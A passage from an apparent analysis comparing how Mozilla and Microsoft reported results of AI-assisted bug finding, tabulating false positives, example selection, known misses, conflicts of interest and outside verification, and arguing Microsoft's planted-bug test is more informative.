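| **False positives:** number of wrong reports and who judged them | Not given | None in the test on planted bugs |
| **Examples:** how the company chose them | Twelve reports, chosen somewhat arbitrarily | Planted bugs and confirmed cases from five years |
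| **Human comparison:** who searched, for how long, with what tools | Engineers' judgement only | No scores from the job candidates who saw the driver |
| **Known misses:** bugs that people found and the model didn't | None listed | One of 28 historical bugs, not described |
| **Interests:** payments, free credits, limits on publication | Mentions working with Anthropic but not the terms | Tested its own system on its own code |
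| **Outside checks:** what others can verify, and when | Twelve full reports, with others normally private for months | The driver's code is private |

Microsoft's report is more useful for testing the claim than Mozilla's better-known statement. Microsoft started with a list of bugs that didn't depend on its system, so it could report any bugs the system missed.

Mozilla could fill in part of the "known misses" row by checking its records on the 41 outside reports that led to fixes in April. It shouldn't need to keep the details secret for long, because it has already fixed all 41 bugs.
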